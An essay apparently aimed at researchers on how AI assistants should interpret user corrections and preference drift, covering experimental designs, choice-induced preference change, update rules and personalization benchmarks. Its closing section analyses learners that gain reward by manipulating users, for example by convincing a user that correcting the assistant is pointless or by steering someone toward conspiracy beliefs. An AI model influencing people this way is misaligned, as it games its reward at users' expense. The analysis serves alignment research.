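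These participants predicted each result and then saw a summary of the failures, which made the errors more noticeable than one repeated greeting would be in a normal working day. The study also measured willingness to use the tool rather than corrections. But if a fault makes some users stop using the tool, they won't respond to the next draft, and the users who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

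Correcting a system can also reduce people's trust in it, which is part of the history effect. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a simulated system that located objects in images. Some only marked whether the system was right, while others also adjusted the boxes it had drawn. The people who adjusted boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate.

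In two further experiments, participants could change which words the system treated as most relevant to a text's topic. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and making these changes had no detectable effect on trust. A planted error in a client's name may therefore affect later corrections differently than a cut the user makes because she likes short emails. The developer would ideally test several faults, including some that are matters of taste.

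Adding a third group that sees the fault but doesn't have to fix it can help check the exclusion condition. For this group, the assistant shows the repeated greeting and then removes it. If these users correct the next draft more often than users who never saw the fault, seeing the fault is enough to affect later corrections. The check is imperfect because watching an assistant catch its own mistake may restore some trust.

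Coppock and Green describe another check, from a 2007 voting experiment. A year after sending people a letter, just before the next election, researchers sent a follow-up to a random sample of the recipients. If the reminder raised turnout, the lasting effect of the original letter might come from remembering it rather than from the habit of voting. A developer could likewise remind a random half of the affected users about the fault just before their next draft.

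### Consent

A planted fault makes someone's work slightly worse. Anthis and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and debriefed participants, even though the errors affected only practice diagrams. An experiment on people's own emails should meet at least that standard.

Users should agree in advance to receive some drafts with deliberate faults, know what kinds of fault to expect, and be able to withdraw without losing access to the assistant. They don't need to know which drafts have the faults until the experiment is over. The warning may make everyone read more carefully, in which case the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the result applies to users who are looking for faults.

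The service also has to catch the faults that users miss. If users correct 90% of faulty drafts, about 18 out of 180 would remain uncorrected, and the assistant should repair those before anyone sends them. Faults in medical notes or contracts are unsuitable even with this safeguard, because a user may act on a draft before sending it.

The service can often improve some drafts instead of planting faults. Suppose a human editor improves one draft for a random half of the users, lowering the chance of a correction from 0.5 to 0.1. In population B, these users correct the next draft with probability 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.356. The difference from 0.50 is again 0.144, and dividing it by the 0.4 reduction again gives 0.36. This still requires the exclusion condition, which can fail if an excellent draft makes the next one look worse by comparison.

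### Random order

Suppose the assistant drafts replies to ten emails before the user opens the first. The service can then show the drafts in random order.

In an ordinary log, the order of tasks often follows the user's day. If client emails arrive in the morning and she is strict about them, she will seem to relax as the day goes on. If the experiment randomizes the order, each email is equally likely to come first or last, so a change in the average correction rate over the session can't come from differences between the emails. It could come from tiredness, learning what the drafts are like, or a reaction to her earlier corrections.

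To narrow this down without planting a fault, the developer can use existing differences in quality among the ten drafts. Suppose users correct one poor draft 90% of the time and each of the others 50%. In population B, an ordinary draft has a 0.644 chance of being corrected if it comes right after the poor one and a 0.50 chance if it comes after another ordinary draft. In A and C, the chance is 0.50 in both cases.

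A contrast between neighbouring drafts could again hide the history effect. Randomizing the order can't solve this, because people who see the poor draft nearly always correct it. It would help here too to include a group that sees the poor draft but has the assistant repair it.

With ten well-chosen orders, each of the ten drafts can appear once in every position and once directly after every other draft. Anthis and colleagues used only two orders, roughly from easiest to hardest and the reverse, to help participants notice patterns in the errors. Each task kept the same neighbours in both orders, so this design would be a poor choice for studying how one draft affects the next.

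Many tasks have a natural order that a service can't change. For example, the user can't approve the reply to a question before she receives the question. So shuffling works best for a backlog of unrelated tasks.

### Asking again

Real drafts are rarely identical, so it is hard to tell from a log whether a user has changed or the drafts have. A service can solve this by showing the user an earlier draft again.

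In each of the three populations, a user who sees the same draft at two consecutive steps gives the same response 68% of the time. When the repeat comes ten steps later, agreement is still 68% in population A but about 50% in B and C. Lasting agreement is therefore evidence of stable differences between users. Fading agreement could come from either a history effect or changing intent, which can be separated by combining repeats with a planted fault.

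A user who sees the same draft again ten minutes later may remember her earlier correction and repeat it. A longer gap makes this less likely but gives her preferences more time to change.

In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied computer scientists using a deep research agent, a system that searches papers and writes a report on a question. Before writing, the agent proposed actions such as adding a section on datasets, and users selected the ones they wanted. Nineteen users made 8,103 of these yes-or-no decisions over five weeks. Five months later, 18 of them selected actions again for four of their own earlier questions.

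Users' new selections predicted their old ones with an F1 score of 0.672. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false selections. The researchers averaged it over selected and unselected actions, and random guessing scored about 0.5 in their main test. GPT-5, given each user's past selections to learn from, predicted the old selections about as well as the users' new ones did, scoring 0.664 on the same questions.

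Individual users' scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Each user made only about 32 decisions, on four questions with eight proposed actions each, so the lowest score could easily come from someone whose choices were only slightly consistent. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

Some users gave reasons for changing their minds. One had first wanted a report to interpret AI hallucinations as a kind of statistical mismatch, but was later "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had asked for definitions of fall detection to suit the intended audience, but didn't need to be told what a fall was when reading the report for themselves. Both reasons describe a change in intent, since neither involves having selected the action before.

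Balepur and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just noise. These examples support that conclusion, but the study can't show how much of the disagreement is noise, because nobody chose again after a short gap. In population A, users disagree with themselves 32% of the time although their preferences never change. A developer could show users some drafts again after an hour and others after five months. Disagreement after an hour would mostly reflect noise, and any additional disagreement after five months would reflect real change.

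People's explanations are also limited evidence. Balepur and colleagues asked users to write five rules describing what they wanted, and GPT-5 predicted the users' selections less well from these rules (0.603) than from their past selections (0.683).

The same data are weak evidence that these preferences did not change quickly over the five weeks. If they had, recent selections should have been clearly better than old ones for predicting users' latest selections. GPT-5 predicted the latest selections about equally well from users' 100 oldest recorded selections and their 100 newest, scoring about 0.66 with each. With 50 selections, the newest did slightly better, at 0.657 compared with 0.629.

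A service can also ask users how likely they are to correct a certain kind of draft. De Paula and Tamer recommend using such answers alongside observed choices. A user in population A who knew herself well would always say 80% or always say 20%, while a user in population C would change her answer with her mood. Stated probabilities would be less noisy than a single yes or no, but being asked may make people think harder about the next draft.

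### Fifty years of the free-choice paradigm

Repeated measurements can mislead when people make a choice between them. Psychologists learned this from the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls, a pattern psychologists call spreading.

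For decades, psychologists took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who has turned down a print she likes can reduce the discomfort by liking it less.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that people whose preferences never change would produce the same pattern. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes an item. If someone rates two prints almost equally and then picks one, she probably liked it more all along than her first rating suggested. Her second rating of it is therefore likely to be higher, even if choosing had no effect on her.

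An experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom illustrates the problem. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which the researchers compared with 50%.

But the right benchmark is about a third, not 50%. There are six ways to rank stickers A, B and C. If a child picks A over B, three remain likely: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C ranks above B in two of these three, so a child with fixed preferences should pick B over C only about a third of the time. The 37% result can therefore be explained without any change in preferences.

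A log of corrections can mislead in the same way. Suppose a user says long and short emails are equally good, shortens a draft, and later says she prefers short ones. Shortening the draft may have changed her mind, or both the edit and her second answer may reflect a preference she already had but didn't express in her first answer.

Chen and Risen tested their argument with 80 students who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. Each student's score was the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell. The average score was 2.20 for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference well within chance. Choosing can't have caused the change in the second group, because those students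 had already finished both rankings.

In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94, so choosing may have had a real effect this time, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

Chen and Risen also analysed the first experiment in one of the traditional ways. They left out the students who chose the lower-ranked print between the rankings, but kept everyone in the group that chose afterwards. This analysis produced a statistically significant effect (p = 0.046), although the proper comparison found none in the same data. A developer who leaves out users who didn't fix a planted fault would introduce the same kind of bias.

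Their paper includes a theorem that spreading must occur under three mild assumptions. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The experimental evidence doesn't depend on the theorem.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. They showed more spreading after difficult choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes spreading as robust and especially high after difficult choices, but this pattern alone can't show that choices change preferences.

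Researchers have since used several designs to avoid the problem:

- **Choosing afterwards.** As in Chen and Risen's experiments, a control group makes its choice after the second rating. Any extra spreading in the group that chose earlier is the effect of choosing. The comparison assumes that choices are equally noisy at both times.
- **Blind choice.** In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people chose between holiday destinations without being able to see what they were choosing, so their choices revealed nothing about their preferences. Their ratings still changed. According to Izuma and Murayama, there was no such change when a computer made the choice.
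- **Indirect choice.** Researchers pair one of two equally rated items with something better and the other with something worse, so that people will probably reject the first and choose the second. Izuma and Murayama point out that this works only if the analysis keeps people who chose unexpectedly.

Izuma and Murayama combined four results from studies that addressed the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of traditional experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no sign that selective publication explained it. Choosing seems to change preferences, but about two-thirds as much as the traditional experiments suggested.

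The effect may depend on the kind of choice. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used a design that closely resembles a planted fault but involves no deception. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be plainly better or plainly worse. The random assignment determined whether they chose or rejected the target, so this choice revealed nothing about their tastes. They later chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

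Across eight such choices, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people and left out 132 who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. Excluding them could cause bias, but these mistakes were about equally common in both groups.

Choosing an obviously better lottery involves no conflict, so there is no dissonance to reduce, and the same is true of fixing a repeated greeting. An experiment that plants obvious faults could therefore find no history effect even if difficult cuts, such as removing a paragraph the user half likes, do affect her later corrections.

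Newer research follows preferences through longer series of choices. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people chose repeatedly among a small set of items and sometimes faced the same pair twice. The best predictions came from assuming that each choice raises the chosen item's value and lowers the rejected item's. This resembles a history effect in corrections, but tastes that drift independently of the choices could produce some of the same pattern. In that case, a choice made after the first presentation of a pair and before the second would reflect a change in taste that it did not cause.

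### Fresh sessions and a fixed learner

If the assistant adapts after a planted fault, the next draft may differ between the groups. To measure the fault's effect on the user alone, the developer has to hold the assistant fixed by switching off its stored notes, keeping the same model version and preparing the next draft in advance. Starting a fresh session removes the earlier conversation from the assistant's context, but it doesn't erase the user's memory or change which stored notes the assistant loads.

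Running the experiment with a fixed assistant and again with one that adapts shows how much the assistant's learning changes the history effect. Suppose the planted fault raises the next correction rate from 0.50 to 0.644 with the fixed assistant, but only to 0.58 with the adapting one. Dividing each increase by 0.4 gives effects of 0.36 and 0.20. Users react to their own corrections in both versions, but the adapting assistant avoids some later corrections by writing better drafts.

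Users may think a learner is changing even when it is fixed. Honeycutt and colleagues kept their systems' accuracy constant, yet people thought the image system got worse over time and the text system got better. A developer who compared only early and late corrections could mistake the effect of either impression for a change in what users want. Comparing randomly assigned groups at the same point in the session avoids this, since both groups have had the same time to form an impression.

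People may also resent an assistant that ignores them. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which giving feedback lowered trust if the leader ignored it. But in their own image experiment, telling participants that the system was learning from them had no significant effect on trust, even though the system never changed. A planted-fault experiment has to keep the assistant fixed for only two drafts, so users have little time to notice that it isn't learning.

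Session breaks can help measure how long a history effect lasts. In both the fault group and the comparison group, the service can randomly show the next draft either immediately or the following morning. If the difference between the groups disappears overnight, the history effect is short-lived. Without the planted fault, a change after the break would be hard to interpret, because a passing mood could also be gone by morning.

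### Designs and explanations

The table shows what each design would find in the three populations.

| Design | A: stable differences | B: history effect | C: changing intent | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault: correction rate at the next draft, with and without the fault | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.644 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | The fault matters only because it causes a correction |
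| Better draft: correction rate at the next draft, with and without the improvement | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.356 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | The better draft doesn't change how the next one looks |
| Random order: correction rate after a poor draft and after an ordinary one | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.644 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | No contrast between neighbouring drafts |
| Asking again: agreement after one step and after ten | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.68 and 0.50 | 0.68 and 0.50 | Users don't simply remember their first response |
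| Planted fault with a fixed learner and with an adapting one | No effect with the fixed learner; any effect with the adapting one passes through its drafts | An effect with the fixed learner, which adaptation may change | Same as A | Users treat both versions alike, apart from the drafts |

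## What the learner should update

Besides knowing why a user corrects drafts, the learner needs a rule for how each correction should change its later output, such as the length of her next email. The working model suggests that the learner should store the constant term, discount the reaction to the previous correction, and track changing intent while giving older evidence less weight.

### An update rule for each population

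In population A, the learner should count corrections and acceptances. Frequent correctors are four times as likely as other users to correct a draft and a quarter as likely to accept one, so each correction multiplies the odds that a user is a frequent corrector by four, and each acceptance divides them by four. Two corrections turn even odds into 16 to 1, which makes the chance that the user corrects a later draft 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765. Old evidence keeps its full weight, so this forecast is the same for the next draft and for a draft ten steps later.

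In population B, all users have the same constant, so the learner has nothing to store about individual users. Only the latest response matters, and its influence shrinks to 36% of its size at each step. The forecast is 0.68 for the next draft and 0.50 ten steps later.

In population C, the learner should track the user's mood. Each correction multiplies the odds of a fussy mood by nine, and each acceptance divides them by nine. The mood may switch between drafts, so the learner shrinks the gap between its estimate and 50% to 56% of its previous size. After two corrections, the probability that the user was in a fussy mood at the second one is 96%, but the probability of a fussy mood at the next draft is only 76%.

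| After two corrections | A: stable differences | B: history effect | C: changing intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of correcting the next draft | 0.765 | 0.68 | 0.707 |
| Chance of correcting the draft ten steps later | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| What to remember | The counts of corrections and acceptances | The latest response | A fading estimate of the mood |

Real users probably both differ from one another and react to their own corrections. Suppose gamma is 1.5, and a user is either strict (a = 0) or lenient (a = −1.5). A strict user corrects 50% of drafts after an acceptance and 82% after a correction. A lenient user corrects 18% after an acceptance and 50% after a correction.

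The email user cut five drafts in a row. If she had accepted the draft before those, the first cut multiplies the odds that she is strict by 2.74. Each of the other four multiplies them by only 1.64, because a lenient user who has just made a cut often makes another. Together, the five cuts turn even odds into about 20 to 1. A learner that ignored the history effect would multiply by 2.74 five times and get about 155 to 1.

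Responses that break a run are the most informative. An acceptance straight after a correction divides the odds that she is strict by 2.74, while an acceptance after another acceptance divides them by 1.64.

### The same forecast can call for different actions

The forecasts for B and C are practically identical ten steps ahead. The difference between B and C matters when the learner can affect whether a correction happens.

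Suppose a user has just made two corrections, and the assistant can spend longer on the next draft to make it perfect, so that any user would accept it. In population A, a perfect draft prevents 0.765 corrections on average, and in C it prevents 0.707, with no effect on later corrections in either. In B, each prevented correction makes the following ones less likely, so the draft prevents 0.68 corrections now and another 0.38 later, for a total of 1.06. If the extra time is as undesirable as 0.9 corrections, the perfect draft is worthwhile only in B.

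Provoking a correction also creates more work for the user in B. An assistant might show a user a rough draft to find out what she would change. In B, each correction she wouldn't otherwise have made leads to 0.56 further corrections on average, compared with none in A and C.

The populations also differ after the user accepts the perfect draft. Her chance of correcting the next ordinary draft is then 0.32 in B but 0.62 in C. Everyone accepts a perfect draft, so in C her acceptance is no evidence about her mood, which has only had one more step to change. A learner that became less cautious at this point would be right in B but too early in C.

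### Acting before the cause is clear

Two corrections in a row have a probability of 0.34 in all three populations, so they don't help the learner decide which population a user belongs to. The learner has to act anyway, and some mistakes are worse than others. The table gives invented penalties for the email example, measured in corrections.

| What the assistant does after the cuts | She has always liked short emails | She was reacting to earlier cuts | She needs short emails this week |
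|---|---|---|---|
| Save "write short emails" as a lasting rule | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Write short emails for this session only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep writing long emails | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Ask her | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the three explanations are equally likely, the average loss is 4 for the lasting rule, 1.67 for the session-only change, 3.67 for no change and 1 for asking. The lasting rule is the best choice only when the learner is more than 83% sure that the preference is stable. If the learner can't ask, that threshold drops to between 56% and 60%, depending on which of the other explanations is more likely.

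People seem to want something like this. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three annotators choose between assistant replies in each of 500 dialogues. When the user's preference was clear and nothing contradicted it, 90% of the choices went to replies that acted on it directly. When the evidence was ambiguous, only 8.5% did, and most of the rest went to replies that asked an open question, checked whether the preference still held, or offered options. Even when the user had clearly changed her mind, only 26% of choices went to replies that simply adopted the new preference, while 68% went to replies that asked a question, checked or offered options.

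Asking people what they prefer has limits. In the study of research-agent users, GPT-5 predicted people's selections less well from rules those people had written than from their past choices. A narrow question, such as whether contract emails should also be this short, is probably easier to answer than a general one about style.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, built a similar choice into a method called CORE. For each attribute in a user's profile, CORE either commits new evidence to the profile, defers the decision or ignores the evidence. To see their argument for this caution, suppose a learner starts with odds of 20 to 1 that a user likes short emails, which is a log-odds of 3. If it treats every passing remark as evidence, and the remarks lower the log-odds by 0.1 per turn on average, the odds fall to 1 to 1 after 30 turns, although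 the user's taste hasn't changed.

However, CORE doesn't keep a lasting store of deferred evidence, so weak hints of a real change spread over several conversations may never add up to an update.

The opposite danger is updating too slowly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* includes a proof about an agent whose user switches preferences at most K times during T tasks. The proof assumes that the agent's instructions and memory always seem to settle what it should do, so it has no reason to ask beforehand, even when it is wrong. An agent that never uses feedback after acting then makes mistakes in proportion to T. If it instead updates after its first mistake following each switch, its mistakes are at most proportional to K. With 1,000 tasks and five switches, that could be about five mistakes instead of hundreds.

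That result depends on feedback that reveals the right action every time. Half the users in population A correct only 20% of drafts, at random. Rewriting the notes after each correction works best for clean switches, but over 1,000 drafts it would lead to about 200 needless changes for each of these noisy but stable users.

*PEARL* (2026) studies drift that slows down and stops. In one simulation, 75% of users changed quickly over three rounds and then kept their new preferences. By the tenth round, a learner that had explored alternatives during the change was 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose its current best guess. *PEARL* leaves out endless drift as unrealistic, but the moods in population C never settle, and neither did the fluctuations in people's perceptual judgments described earlier. Exploration may therefore not help after a temporary change, such as a bad morning, even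 if it helps after a lasting one, such as a new job.

### Learning from edits

An edit contains three kinds of evidence, which Misra and colleagues use separately and together. The edited text is an example of what to write. The pair of texts shows that the user prefers her version to the draft. The size of the edit is a quantity the assistant can try to reduce. The edited text is misleading if users fix only part of a bad draft, because the assistant then learns to copy half-fixed text.

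The theory links edits to preferences through what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π(y′ | x) / π(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user in context x edits draft y into y′, and π is the ideal assistant. If users turn long drafts into short ones three times as often as they turn short ones into long ones, the ideal assistant is three times as likely to write the short version as the long one.

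A history effect can distort this ratio. Suppose that on a fresh morning a user shortens a long draft with probability 0.3 and lengthens a short one with probability 0.1, a ratio of 3. Just after she makes a cut, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05, a ratio of 12. If half of the drafts in the log follow a cut, the average probabilities are 0.45 and 0.075, so the learner infers a ratio of 6, twice her fresh-morning ratio.

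After training, Misra and colleagues let the assistant choose among several versions of itself, favouring those with low average edit costs and those it has tried less often. In their experiments with simulated users, this combination performed better across a range of settings than relying on one kind of evidence. A history effect would make the comparison between versions less fair. In population B, a good version that takes over after a correction has a 0.68 chance of being corrected on its first ordinary draft, compared with 0.32 if it takes over after an acceptance. The average also weights old and recent edits equally, which suits stable preferences but not drifting ones.

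### How well current systems follow a change

Most tests of changing intent use changes that the user states outright. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user gives an AI model a task over many turns, replacing some details and withdrawing some requirements. The paper's benchmark, IntentFlux, scores the final answer with each task's original grader. On 627 tasks, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the average numbers of withdrawn requirements and replaced details rose from 0.61 to 2.50 and from 0.95 to 2.24, respectively.

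The harder conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13. A control on a separate set of 125 tasks had the same number of turns but no changes. It scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 for tasks given in a single message and far above the 0.469 for conversations with changes, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But the control also stated the whole task in the first turn, so part of the gap could come from spreading the information across turns.

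That part can be large. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, compared different versions of the same 414 tasks across eight models:

| How the user presents the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with extra clarification | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a proposed change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
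| Spread out, with a proposed change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Spreading out the task hurt performance far more than changing it did. Still, a change that the user considered and rejected hurt more than one she adopted, even though rejecting it left the task unchanged. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. An assistant that keeps notes could make the same mistake by saving an idea that the user raised and then rejected.

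*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) controlled for length differently. GPT-5.1 solved 98.0% of 200 school maths problems when it received each in one message, and 87.0% when each was spread over four turns with three changes or additions. Adding three turns that repeated earlier content left accuracy at 87.5%, but adding three turns with further changes or additions lowered it to 82.0%. The difference between those last two results is only 11 problems, but it suggests that extra turns are harmless in themselves. The kind of change matters more. Two revised details alone left accuracy at 96.5%, while two switches to a different question reduced it to 87.0%.

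A model given the user's current intent may still not follow it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a tracker that lists the requirements still in force, which raised one model's score from 0.367 to 0.467. A correct list raised it to 0.549, still well below the single-message score. The tracker also didn't clearly outperform simple recaps that used as much computation.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with corrections from real coding sessions. They tested six models on 29 checks of whether an agent followed a preference its user had already expressed. Agents passed 32% of the checks with no record of the preferences and 55% when given all the rules. They passed 70% when each rule specified where it applied and a checker tested the result.

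TellOnce first decides whether a correction should last and whether it applies everywhere or only to one project. It doesn't save instructions meant for a single task, and it keeps a correction inactive if its scope is unclear. In tests with simulated users, TellOnce violated fewer preferences than four alternatives in all six combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate was 35% with TellOnce and 74% with the next best method.

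TellOnce handles scope more carefully than time. It can revise or replace a rule after later feedback, but it removes one only when the user explicitly retracts it. If the email user shortened five drafts during a busy week and TellOnce saved that as a general rule, the rule would still apply when she went back to explaining contracts, until she said otherwise.

Dey and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark tests whether models detect that an old preference has become doubtful. It follows 250 simulated people over 25,006 turns in five languages. About 10% of these people, the control group, have no planned change in preferences. Across eight models, 83% of replies used a suitable strategy when the preference was clear, but only 37% did when it was uncertain and 48% when the person had revised it. When picking from a list, the models chose a suitable reply in 82% of the uncertain cases, but when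 writing their own, they mostly kept acting on the old preference. *PersonaMem-v3* reports a related weakness in a test of short-term preferences that had expired, where even the best system relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

### None of these tests looks for a history effect

A control group without drift can reveal whether a learner changes its notes for no reason, but not whether one correction causes another.

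| Source | Where changes in preferences come from | Treatment of history effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cao and colleagues; Tack and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | A script | Every change is a change of intent |
| Dey and colleagues | A script, with no changes in the control group | Every change is a change of intent |
| *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* | Switches between preferences | The proof assumes the switches and doesn't test their cause |
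| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed profiles for the simulated users in the main tests | Preferences don't react to earlier corrections |
| Misra and colleagues | No changes over time | The theory rules them out |

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) comes closer. In its scripted events, an assistant follows a user's old preference, this has an unwelcome consequence, and the user states a new rule, so the assistant's behaviour causes the change within the story. But every memory system tested receives the same event in the same words, so the benchmark measures whether the systems retain the new rule, not whether the experience changed the user.

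Evidence from real people is also incomplete. In *CAPTURE* (2026), 40 participants used an assistant over four to six sessions and labelled each preference it had extracted as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. The "temporary" label could describe either the effect of a busy week or a reaction to the last few corrections, which require different updates.

Benchmark designers could add a history effect with little extra work by simulating users with a gamma of 1.5 and a fixed taste. They could then count how often a learner saves a new preference after a run of corrections, which would always be a mistake because the users' taste doesn't change. Repeating the test on users with the same taste and a gamma of zero would show how many of those mistakes came from the history effect.

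### When the learner caused the change

Suppose an assistant's clumsy drafts have made a user fussy, so that she now cuts sentences she would have left alone a month ago. The assistant could write to her current standards or to her earlier ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise way to state the problem. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which a learner's actions change the situation and a single reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

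Different versions of the same person can disagree about what the learner should do. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him one scores −100 by his original standards and +100 by his new ones. A learner that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and comes out ahead from the third, so it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

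Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal strategy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the learner did nothing. They prove this for a simple case with two cognitive states and one irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than any strategy could achieve without it, a learner that maximizes the sum of rewards as they occur will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

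Corrections can create this incentive too. The planner with ten drafts left, described earlier, makes about two corrections on average if she correctly believes that each has a 50% chance of working. If she believes the assistant never learns, she makes none. A learner that only tries to minimize corrections would therefore benefit from convincing her that correcting it is pointless. Her expected loss would rise from about 4 to 10, even though the log would show fewer corrections.

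Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted learner is more likely to use it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | It can reward making her easier to please |
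| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | It ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been at each step without the learner | It gives no credit for helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the learner may not alter how she develops | It often permits almost nothing |
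| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | It still allows clickbait and limits what the learner can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers right | The designer has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of which may be worse off than if the learner did nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

A learner that judges everything by the initial reward gains nothing from changing that standard, but it can still cause the person's preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A learner that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then dislikes, and keeps him there.

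A learner has good reason to respect preferences it helped to change. The user has to live with the next decision as she is now, and overruling her for the sake of her earlier self can be paternalistic. People also use some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, because they want to be influenced. A writing assistant may teach its user to notice padding, and it would be odd to keep padding her emails because she used not to mind. A formal model also cannot identify the bad changes by itself. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe sinister or welcome influence, depending on the situation they are taken to represent.

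One argument against counting a changed preference in full is that a learner can then improve its score by changing people instead of serving them. Their later approval doesn't justify the change, because the learner produced that approval. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her later satisfaction, soothing her worries might be easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

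These arguments conflict less if the developer separates what the assistant does for a user from what it gets credit for. The assistant can write the short emails a newly fussy user wants, while the developer leaves out of its training score whatever part of the change in the user's preferences the assistant caused. This requires an estimate of how large that part is, which a planted-fault experiment can help provide. The separation removes the direct reward for making users easier to please, though not every incentive for influence, as the poet's case shows.

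The weight the earlier preference deserves also depends on the stakes and on what the person asked for. If the assistant follows a user's passing taste for short emails, she loses little and can change her mind next week. Alice has more to lose, and she told the assistant in advance which of her future requests to refuse.
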